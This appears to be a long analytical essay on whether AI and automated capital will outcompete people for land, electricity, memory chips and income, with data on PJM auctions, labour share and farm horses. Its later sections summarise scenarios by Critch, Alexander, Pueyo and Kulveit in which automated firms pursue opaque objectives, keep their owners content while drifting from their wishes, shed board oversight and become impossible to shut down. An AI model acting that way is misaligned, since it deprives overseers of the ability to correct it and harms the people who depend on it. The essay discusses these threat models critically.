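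In early 2025, Epoch AI's essay put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Its main reason is that invention cannot offset scarcity forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument about the very long run, but it gives little guidance about the next 20 years, so the 20-year estimate is mostly a guess.

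### Farm rents and solar rents

Farmers in the United States already compete with power producers for land. Cropland rented for about $160 an acre in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Solar developers commonly offer several hundred dollars an acre, and sometimes well over a thousand. A tenant farmer who pays $16,000 a year for 100 acres cannot match an offer of $100,000, so the landlord earns more rent and the tenant loses the field.

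Yet solar farms have not replaced American agriculture, because developers want little of the land. A solar farm needs a buyer for its electricity, a permit and a connection to a power line with spare capacity. A field next to a substation may attract an offer of $1,000 an acre while one ten miles away attracts none. Each new solar farm also lowers the price of electricity at midday, which makes the next one less profitable.

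Solar farms producing as much electricity as the United States uses would cover roughly 14 million acres, assuming seven acres per megawatt of capacity and average output of a quarter of the maximum. That is less than 2% of the country's roughly 880 million acres of farmland. American farmers already use more than twice as much land as the solar farms would need to grow corn for ethanol, most of which is burned in cars.

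Rapid growth could change this. If electricity demand doubled every two years and solar farms supplied all of it, they would cover an area equal to all American farmland after about 12 years. The choice between crops and panels would then be serious. An acre of good corn holds enough food energy for about 20 people, and an acre of panels could run roughly 20 of the most powerful AI chips and their cooling. But American electricity use took about ten years to double even in the fastest decades of the 20th century. Panels can also go on roofs and in deserts.

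Sunlight is still abundant. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that humans use about 0.1% of the energy Earth receives from the sun, but their estimate is roughly ten times too high. The lower figure makes energy look less like an immediate limit, although collecting sunlight still takes land and materials.

### The "predator-prey" equation

Machines could also take resources without outbidding anyone. That is the idea behind X_A in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the output that AI agents use up without giving people what they value. One example is a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. The paper calculates X_A as:

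X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work that agents do, s_v is the share of it that people can check, and τ is the agents' alignment, from 0 to 1. If agents do 100 units of work, of which people can check 60%, and alignment is 0.8, then X_A is (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × 100, or 8.

The paper then subtracts this loss from the resources available for investment:

change in capital = Y − C − X_A − δK

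C is human consumption and δK is the capital that wears out. With an output of 100, consumption of 70, wear of 15 and X_A of 8, capital grows by 7. If the agents' work triples and nothing else changes, X_A rises to 24 and capital shrinks by 9. Output would normally rise too, so the danger is that X_A grows faster than output.

These equations subtract units of agents' work from units of output, as if the two were interchangeable. They also assume that checked work is entirely safe and that a fixed fraction of unchecked work is a complete loss. The paper predicts that people will become worse at checking because automation removes the junior jobs where they used to learn, though it says training in simulations could prevent this.

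Biologists use "predator-prey" for models in which predators multiply when prey is plentiful and starve when it is scarce. In these two equations, X_A neither grows from consuming capital nor shrinks from running out of it. Fraud or badly built bridges could enter the calculation in the same way. The equations therefore describe waste, which might be large, but they do not establish that machines live off people.

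The paper also allows for the view that AI systems are humanity's successors, in which case X_A would count as their consumption and not as a loss. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of X_A, since a tutoring program that fails its students uses electricity but doesn't necessarily enjoy anything.

It suggests limiting how much work agents do until people can check more of it. With the figures above, a society willing to accept a loss of 4 units could allow 50 units of agents' work. If people learned to check 80% of the work, the society could allow 100 units for the same loss.

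### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then replaced. A yearbook entry reproduced in *1938* (2013) counts 21.4 million horses on American farms at their peak in 1915, and 10.8 million at the start of 1939. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives figures for horses and mules together:

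| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

By 1960 the United States had just over 3 million horses and mules, nearly 90% fewer than 40 years earlier, according to *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*. Csorba cites a 1943 study from the American South in which tractors cut the cost of some work by up to half compared with mules.

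Earlier machines had created work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway reduced the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years. But rail passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. That record was a very poor guide to the 50 years after 1910, because the railway engine had replaced horses at only one task, while motor vehicles eventually replaced them at nearly every task.

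Cheaper feed did not stop tractors from replacing horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time, and tractors did not make those much cheaper.

Unlike horses, which could not learn to drive tractors, workers have often become more productive by using new machines. But new machines can be added much faster than new workers. A commenter on *What About the Horses* estimates that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a human worker, and about 20 minutes to start another AI worker.

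More importantly, people, unlike horses, own land, houses and companies, can live off savings, and can vote for taxes and benefits. Farmers also decided how many foals to breed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that wages can fall below the cost of upkeep, but much weaker evidence that people would disappear as a result.

Horse numbers later recovered because people liked horses and could afford to keep them. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* gives a more recent figure of about 10 million, which isn't limited to farms, and many of those horses are kept for pleasure. The recovery is only partly reassuring for people, because a person with no property, no vote and no useful work would also depend on other people's goodwill.

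### Cheaper goods, ownership and taxes

Automation could make necessities cheap enough for even a very low wage to cover them. Suppose that of the clerk's $1 subsistence, $0.40 pays for land and energy and $0.60 for everything else. If automation cuts the $0.60 to $0.06, subsistence costs $0.46 and the clerk can live on $0.50 after all. But if competition from machines also doubles the cost of land and energy, subsistence costs $0.86 and $0.50 is not enough. The outcome depends on whether wages or the cost of necessities falls faster. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, and producing food takes a lot of energy.

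Income from property is a more promising answer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict in *Life after work* that wages will collapse while most people become much better off, because people also earn money from investments. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, published the essay on its website, but the argument is sound, though incomplete. In the middle column of the land example, pay halves and the population as a whole still has more to live on. But an average doesn't show how unevenly property is owned. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, which is too little to replace their wages.

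Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing things in fixed supply, because a tax cannot reduce the amount of land. In the last column of the land example, machines owned everything and no people survived. In the same economy, a tax of about 56% on land rent would support 100 people, with 800 machines instead of 1,600. Total output would fall from 400 to 300, but people would receive 100 of it.

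A tax on computing works differently, because people can respond by building fewer data centres. That reduces the revenue from the tax, but it helps if the aim is to slow the competition for electricity. Korinek points out that governments now depend heavily on taxing wages, so they would need another source of revenue if wages collapsed. He suggests taxing consumption first, and later the accumulation of AI capital.

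The payments would also have to keep up with prices. A grant of $10 a day is enough when food and shelter cost $10, but not when bidding for land pushes the cost to $20. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest adjusting payments regularly to the prices of scarce resources. Their alternative is a human "reservation", where people would hold land and energy rights that they could not sell to machines. They think a ban on sales may be necessary because machines could make high offers and people may be less patient. But a ban would stop someone from selling a field to pay for an operation. Like the taxes, it would also work only if the machines and their owners obeyed the law.

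## Evidence on who is getting the resources

When a data centre outbids a family for electricity, it may be using that electricity to stream a film to the family next door. In that case, one household has outbid another through the data centre.

### What would count as crowding out

In the bread example, the fund that never eats left Ann and Ben with 10 loaves between them. If it had been using the bread to make something for Ann, Ann and Ben would really have been competing with each other. So higher prices for electricity or chips don't by themselves show that capital is displacing people.

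A stricter test has three parts. People must end up with less of the resource than before, because a smaller share of a growing total can still be a larger amount. The loss must last longer than suppliers need to respond, which is about two years for a memory chip factory and longer for most power stations. And what the machines make with the resource must go mainly into more machines rather than back to people as goods, services or income.

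If only the first part holds, the evidence shows an ordinary shortage. If the first two hold but the output goes to richer people, the cause is that markets weight demand by purchasing power, as they did long before computers.

### Electricity around the world

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of world demand, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. American data centres used 224 TWh in 2025, a little over 5% of the country's electricity, and the IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in American demand up to 2030.

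Elsewhere, people's own needs account for more of the growth in demand. Data centres added about 70 TWh in 2025, roughly 8% of the global increase in electricity demand. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes of growth, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, as summarised in 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), projects that cooling will make up more than 40% of the growth in energy demand to 2035. In emerging economies outside China, about 85% of households face extreme heat, but fewer than 20% own an air conditioner.

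About 730 million people still have no electricity, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The 70 TWh that data centres added to their consumption in one year would have given each of them almost 100 kilowatt-hours, enough for some lights, a phone charger and a fan. But villages in Chad go without electricity because they lack power lines and the money to pay for them, not because data centres in Virginia took their power. More than 1.1 billion people had no electricity in 2010, well before the AI boom. The comparison shows whose wants the market serves first, but not that machines have made the poorest people worse off.

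### The PJM capacity auctions

PJM, which runs the power grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC, offers stronger evidence of competition. Its region includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Power stations on PJM's grid earn money by selling electricity and by promising to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys these promises in capacity auctions.

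*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, includes a table of the prices and the total cost of each auction.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

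The last three prices would have been higher without a cap.

A small increase in demand can raise prices sharply because PJM pays every power station the price of the last one it needs. Suppose customers need 100 megawatts and the price is $50 per megawatt, so they pay $5,000. A data centre then needs 4 megawatts more, and the only spare plant charges $75. Every plant now receives $75, and the original customers pay $7,500 for the same 100 megawatts. The forecast of peak demand for 2027/28 was about 5,250 megawatts higher than the previous year's. PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of those megawatts to data centres, which is only about 4% of the capacity it bought.

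Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). BTW Media gives the monitor's total for the last four auctions as $29.4 billion, or 46% of the cost. Much of this was for data centres that didn't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, such data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

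A household that adds 2 kilowatts to peak demand would pay about $21 a year for capacity at the 2024/25 price and about $237 at the latest price. By the monitor's estimate, data centres would account for about $90 of the $237. Actual bills vary because many suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts, and so don't pay the auction price. Capacity is only part of a bill. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for 9% of all wholesale power costs in the region in the first part of 2026, while those costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion.

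Households in the region still have electricity but have paid more for it, and much of the extra money has gone to the owners of existing power stations. So far this is mainly a transfer from one group of people to another, caused by data centres.

Some analysts put most of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in it will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They estimate that power bills in the region rose by about 20%. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the American grid, so it gains if customers distrust PJM's. But the monitor has also complained that PJM introduced a new auction design before fully testing it. Both explanations can be right, since a jump in price may require both extra demand and a badly designed auction. In that case, there is no single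 correct figure for data centres' share of the cost.

It is too early to say whether the shortage will last, because prices have been high only since mid-2024 and a gas turbine can take about five years to arrive. In the July 2026 auction, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target and bought only 525 megawatts from new or upgraded plants (PJM 2026). The New Jersey report says investors are holding back because they can't tell how many data centres will appear or whether PJM will change its rules.

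The rules may well change. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone the December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. The monitor wants new data centres to bring their own power supply or buy it separately on 15-year contracts. PJM is also working on a scheme to give other customers priority by connecting large data centres on condition that they use less power when supply is short.

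### Why more demand can lower bills

Electricity systems have large fixed costs, so an extra customer can make power cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain, sells a billion kilowatt-hours and spends 5 cents on fuel for each. It has to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid needs no new equipment, the price can fall to 13 cents. If the grid has to spend $60 million a year on new equipment and spreads the cost over all customers, the price rises to 17.8 cents. If the data centre pays that $60 million itself, everyone else pays 13 cents.

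Spencer and Singh compared changes in demand and retail prices between 2019 and 2024 across American states, the European Union and three Asian countries, and found only a weak relationship. American states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases, which agrees with earlier research by Ryan Wiser and colleagues.

This is consistent with the PJM figures, because the first of the high auction prices took effect in June 2025, after the comparison ends, and because statewide averages can hide local increases. Together, they suggest that data centres are harmless or even helpful to other customers while a grid has spare capacity, but raise their costs once that capacity runs out.

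Data centres draw power steadily, at 75–90% of their own peak on average, which helps other customers by making good use of power stations. But many reserve far bigger grid connections than they use, partly because they install their computers gradually, and this can block capacity that other customers need. Virginia has approved a separate class of electricity rates for very large users from 2027, with minimum charges and exit fees. Quebec's state power company wants to charge data centres about twice what other large customers pay.

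### Memory chips

The competition is more direct for memory chips, because AI systems and phones use memory made from the same silicon wafers. A leading AI system contained less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023, and Spencer and Singh expect more than 1,000 by 2027. AI systems use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer per gigabyte as phone memory does. One 1,000-gigabyte system therefore uses as much wafer as about 750 cheap phones with 4 gigabytes each. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. By late 2025, stocks had fallen from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

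A price rise like this hurts poorer buyers most. Suppose the memory in a $150 phone used to cost its maker $5 and now costs $50. If the maker passes on the extra $45, the phone costs 30% more. A $1,000 phone with three times as much memory goes up by only 13.5%.

A person in Lagos who can spend $150 on a phone is therefore competing for memory chips with some of the richest companies in the world. But prices alone don't show how many people have gone without a phone or computer, so it is uncertain whether the first part of the test is met.

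It is also doubtful that the displacement will last. Manufacturers are building factories, and Spencer and Singh report that the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Memory makers have often built too much after shortages, and prices collapsed in 2019 and 2023. If memory is still this scarce in about 2030, the case for lasting displacement will be much stronger.

### Water

Data centres' water use looks small nationally but can be large locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed another 211 billion. American farmers withdraw about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation, which is more in two days than data centres and their power stations consumed in a year. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than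 a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Whether other people go short depends on the local river and the terms of the contract, which national totals don't show.

### Who uses and owns the data centres

The third part of the test depends on where the output goes. AI-focused data centres used less than a third of all data centre electricity in 2025. The rest ran things like video streaming, email, online shops and company records, most of which serve people directly or help firms that do.

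Many people use AI for their own purposes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, found that about 73% of consumer messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work. But message counts are a poor guide to electricity use. Spencer and Singh calculate that if a simple AI query replaced every ordinary internet search, this would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. A request to make a video or run an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query. No comprehensive statistics show how much AI each kind of customer uses.

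Some of the computing goes into building more AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. By that estimate, the machines' output went mainly into making better machines. The figures cover only one company in one year, and OpenAI has gained many more users since.

Large technology companies planned to invest about $715 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. Spencer and Singh say this would absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate. The companies have also borrowed heavily. For now, the owners are reinvesting nearly everything, as Marx's circuit requires. But they expect to get their money back, and a company that kept disappointing them would find it harder to raise more.

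Those owners are people, but they are not representative of the population. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households, and the poorer half own about 1%. Foreign investors and pension funds also hold many shares. If data centres become very profitable, most of the income will go to people who were already rich. They may spend it, give it away or build more data centres. Only the last would fit the analogy, because the returns on capital would go into more capital.

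### Wages and consumption

In the United States, workers' share of business income fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Of the long-run figures, this one best fits the crowding-out view. But output per person rose by roughly 40% over the same period, so workers' smaller share was still worth about a fifth more per person.

The decline in labour's share of income is also less universal than it looks. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in 2014 that labour's share of companies' income had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since the mid-1970s. They attributed about half of this to cheaper capital goods, which encouraged firms to replace workers. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later removed housing from the figures, corrected for self-employment, and found that the share had fallen in the United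 States but stayed fairly stable in most other rich countries. Matthew Rognlie found that most of the long-run rise in capital's share in rich countries came from housing, which points to landlords and homeowners rather than machines.

Labour's share only measures who earns the income, so finding out who gets the goods requires looking at consumption. Nick Land's theory implies that household consumption should fall as a share of output. In the United States that share rose from about 61% in 1980 to 68% in 2024. In Germany it has stayed a little above half for decades. In India it fell from about three-quarters to about 60%, but Indians also became richer and could afford to save more.

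China, where investment took the largest share of output, fits Land's description best. Household consumption fell from just over half of output in the early 1980s to about 35% in 2010, then recovered to about 40%. Much of the rest went into factories, railways and apartment blocks. But the state did much to cause this by holding down the interest people earned on savings and steering cheap loans to industry. And despite their smaller share of output, Chinese households consume more than ten times as much per person as they did in 1980.

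Investment has been roughly a quarter of world output since the 1970s, with no clear upward trend. The AI boom could change this. The $715 billion the companies plan to spend in 2026 equals more than 2% of American output, although they will spend part of it abroad.

### Energy, food and length of life

World energy use per person has risen by about a third since 1970, but this evidence is ambiguous because the figure includes the energy that factories and data centres use. In the United States, energy use per person is more than a fifth below its peak in the 1970s, yet Americans are not short of energy. They have more efficient cars and refrigerators, and other countries now make many of the goods they buy.

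Hunger is a more direct measure. The United Nations estimates that the share of people who did not get enough to eat fell from about 12% in 2005 to under 8% in the late 2010s. It rose to nearly 9% around the time of the pandemic and was 8.2% in 2024, or about 673 million people. Wars, the pandemic and food prices explain most of the rise, and no one has shown that competition from machines contributed. Cropland per person has fallen by more than half since 1961, but the food supply per person has grown by about a third, so land has not become the limit that Malthus feared.

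Global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 in 2024. The stock of capital goods grew much faster than the population over those decades, so this rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that capital has been depriving people of what they need. There were setbacks, including a fall in the United States between 2014 and 2017, partly because of opioid deaths. Companies that profited from selling opioids harmed people by supplying the drugs, not by outbidding people for a scarce resource.

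These gains came while firms needed many people as workers and customers. Keeping people fed, healthy and educated was often good for business, and people could strike or vote for more. The record is strong evidence against the claim that growing capital always deprives people, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if firms stopped needing them. For comparison, the number of horses in English transport was still rising in 1901, before motor vehicles replaced them.

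## An economy that could run without people

A human-independent economy would be a network of production and trade that could maintain itself and grow without human workers, managers or customers. It might still have human owners. Anyone who predicts that such an economy would harm people has to explain how companies could stop needing people and why the owners would not collect the proceeds and share them.

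### Replacing people one role at a time

In *Ascended Economy?*, written partly under Nick Land's influence, Scott Alexander imagines replacing the battery maker's people one by one. A program replaces the inventor by trying out variations on a design and keeping the best. Robots replace the workers, a business-running program replaces the chief executive, and an automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the human customers disappear too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the result would be what Alexander calls a "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless" economy, in which mines and factories would keep expanding although no person wanted what they made.

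Korinek's point that machines can do the buying also applies to customers, who look like the hardest people to replace. Alexander imagines one company that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they don't need anyone else. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build. If it mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out, 100 robots yield enough steel to build 120, and the loop grows. If it mines enough for only 8 tonnes, 100 robots yield enough to build 80, and the loop eventually dies out. A real loop would also need electricity, computer chips, bearings and much else, so far more companies would have to take part.

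Alexander then raises an objection to his own scenario. The first companies sold things to people, later companies sold things to those companies, and so on, so all demand should trace back to people, and so should all investment. A closed loop could then form only by accident, because nobody has a reason to pay for one. But he worries that in a long chain each company might serve the next one slightly badly. If each link passed on 98% of what the customer wanted, only about 13% would be left after a hundred links.

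Small loops sometimes form by accident. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million on Amazon. One program kept its price slightly below its rival's, while the other kept its price about 27% higher than the first. Nobody paid that price, and it collapsed once people noticed. The programs could keep raising prices without any new physical inputs, whereas a loop of mines and factories has to keep getting land, ore and permits from somebody.

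Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He also allowed that governments might give every citizen shares in the automated companies, which he thought would be very good for a while. After that, the outcome would depend on the goals of the companies' software. For example, a program designed to maximise shareholder value might raise the share price in ways that killed the shareholders.

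### Firms that keep everything they earn

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo gives a reason why owners might lose out even if the software works as intended. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* is a thought experiment in which programmers have learned to give AI the goals they choose, and governments leave markets almost entirely alone. The earnings that all firms together keep for reinvestment are:

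RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is what firms produce, wL is wages, iK is the dividends and interest that households receive, δK is the wear on capital goods, and g is taxes. Suppose output is 100, wages are 55, dividends and interest are 15, wear is 15 and taxes are 10. Firms then keep 5. If they paid nothing to workers, owners or governments and still produced 100, they would keep 85.

Pueyo argues that firms can grow faster if they keep more of what they earn, so competition favours the firms that pay people least. Wages would fall to the minimum or disappear. Dividends would disappear too, because a firm with no owners, or one owned by other firms, could outgrow a firm that had to pay households. Pueyo calls the role of human owners "parasitic", and adds that parasites in nature survive high death rates by breeding fast, which shareholders can't do.

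Pueyo finds some hope in this, because if the rich would be no safer than anyone else, they too have a reason to change course. Pueyo recommends degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy that shares more and uses fewer resources. One tool would be a public score of each firm's social and environmental record. Buyers and governments could use it to favour firms that treat people well, so that competition would select for good treatment rather than growth.

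The argument about dividends is weaker than the one about wages. A firm can enrich its owners without paying dividends. Amazon paid none in its first 25 years as a public company, and its shareholders made fortunes by selling their shares. Firms without ordinary owners also exist. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the German engineering company, and takes only a small part of the profit. Such firms can do well, but they have not driven out firms with ordinary shareholders, perhaps because a firm that promises investors nothing has trouble raising money from them.

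### The production web, step by step

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the most detailed version of the story in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
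2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade heavily with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of these firms develops an engineering assistant, which can also improve the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
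5. The web sells people excellent goods at very low prices. Its companies roughly aim to maximise production, but their real objectives are buried in software that nobody can read.
6. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening.
7. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Competition law is no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains.
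8. People finally realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended for anyone to shut them down.
9. The companies use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch varies the story to show that competitive pressure produces the same result whichever firm or government takes each step. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. When a group is walking to a restaurant, persuading everyone to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member, and the same may be true here. Critch therefore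 wants people to reduce the pressure on all the competitors as well as make each AI system care about human survival.

A reader reviewing the story under the post objects that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient choice, when big companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel. The Indian weaving firms and American retailers described earlier support this objection, but if a few efficient firms could outgrow the rest, inefficiency elsewhere would only delay the process. A more serious difficulty is that the story depends on cheap goods to keep people quiet between steps 3 and 7, when they still control armies, courts and power grids yet do nothing effective.

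Critch also tells a version that takes less than two years, in which automated factories each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. No factory comes close to that speed, so the slower versions deserve more attention.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which people play a more active part in their own downfall. They befriend humanoid robots and campaign for their rights, and some countries ban the ownership of intelligent machines as a form of slavery. By 2030 the robots earn their own money and become the world's main producers and consumers. Covering fields with solar panels for machines then pays better than growing food, and most people starve. This version explains how owners lose their property, which the 2021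 story leaves vague. Legislators could also prevent the outcome at an identifiable point, by refusing to let machines own things.

### Gradual disempowerment

In these stories, the economy no longer serves people, and the other institutions fail to stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken all the institutions together, without a sudden takeover.

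The paper "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these institutions need people. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if its leaders don't care about them. If machines could do the work, people would lose much of their influence, and institutions would have less reason to look after them. Companies that profited from this could also spend money on lobbying and persuasion, so governments might not correct the problem.

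Kulveit and colleagues cite the large shares of American output that go to household consumption and wages as evidence of how much the economy depends on people. They describe labour's share as stable for over a century. Its recent fall makes that description less convincing, but both shares are still far from what they would be in an economy that could run without people.

Oil states offer a rough test of the argument about governments. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait get most of their revenue from oil rather than from taxing their citizens' wages, and neither is a democracy. Both still spend heavily on their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government that needs its people less may give them less say, but it doesn't necessarily abandon them, and good institutions can survive the change. All these governments still need people to staff the police and the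 army, but a fully automated state would not.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might live better than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looked rich. This could happen in three ways.

Machines could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. This is the competition that Korinek models, and it has the clearest mechanism.

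Companies could also stop providing things that only people need. Suppose a network of refrigerated trucks and warehouses costs $1 billion a year and supplies 100 million customers, so each pays $10. If 90 million of them lose their incomes, the other 10 million have to pay $100 each, and some of them will stop buying too. Food could become unaffordable even if machines weren't competing for the trucks. Governments have dealt with milder cases by subsidising rural post and railways, so they could prevent this fairly easily while they were still willing to pay.

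Finally, markets could become so fast and complicated that people could no longer take part in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they don't understand. Failing to understand the economy would not starve anyone by itself. Farmers feed cattle because they want the beef, and a well-designed automated economy might feed people it no longer needed. But people who didn't understand the economy would find it much harder to notice rising land prices or failing supply chains in time to respond.

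### Why would a company stop serving its owners?

In the comments under Critch's 2021 post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI with human feedback, asked why any of these scenarios would happen to a company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted. Competition may force a company to produce, save and invest efficiently, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. An AI chief executive could compete as hard as its rivals and still pay the shareholders. If food ran short, it would try to secure food for them. Christiano therefore thought the companies in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

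Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small errors compound. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. He then described how a company might drift. At first, its AI chief executive meets the board regularly so that the board can correct it. But the meetings slow the company down and rivals are giving theirs up, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, although the AI warns that it will then serve the board less well. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but they fail to agree, a situation called a multipolar trap. Competition law can make such agreements harder to reach.

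Christiano replied that an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. The two therefore disagreed partly about what "misalignment" means. Their more important disagreement was about how much a company or a person would lose by putting human interests first.

Christiano thought the loss would be tiny. In his example, someone saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%. By the time the world economy has grown 10,000-fold, he says, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fall is actually closer to a third:

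| Share of income saved | Growth in the saver's wealth | Share of the economy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

People who grew this rich could live well on a small part of their income, so they could stay near the top of the table. Even the saver in the last row becomes 105 times richer. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, that saver could buy only about a hundredth as much land as before.

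Human oversight also slows growth. If regular board meetings halved a company's growth rate, the company would end up roughly where the 50% saver does. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how much growth owners lose by keeping AI faithful to them. They lose little if AI stays faithful without supervision, and Christiano is then right that competition alone won't hurt them. Critch's trap becomes much more plausible if AI needs constant correction by people, who get slower relative to it every year.

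Critch's account applies to a narrow range of cases. If a few people could correct the AI in an afternoon, most boards would have little reason to stop doing so. If correcting it took much of the effort that went into training it, the AI was badly misaligned from the start, as Christiano says. The account is most plausible when corrections are easy but rivals make thousands of decisions while the board is meeting. Large companies may well reach that point, and no developer can yet guarantee that its AI will stay faithful without checks. In that sense the technical problem comes first, and competition makes it more dangerous.

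Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world's output and an even larger share of its computing industry. They already regulate companies over dangers much smaller than extinction, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Critch was less confident and estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more societies would race each other to extinction this century.

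Critch also suggested that people or systems that care only about power might cooperate across borders and gradually overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business, and one that sold them at a good price would be doing what its American owners wanted. Critch thought automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but such a deal could benefit their owners too, so he still hasn't explained how this cooperation would overwhelm their societies.

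### Critch's odds and his remedy

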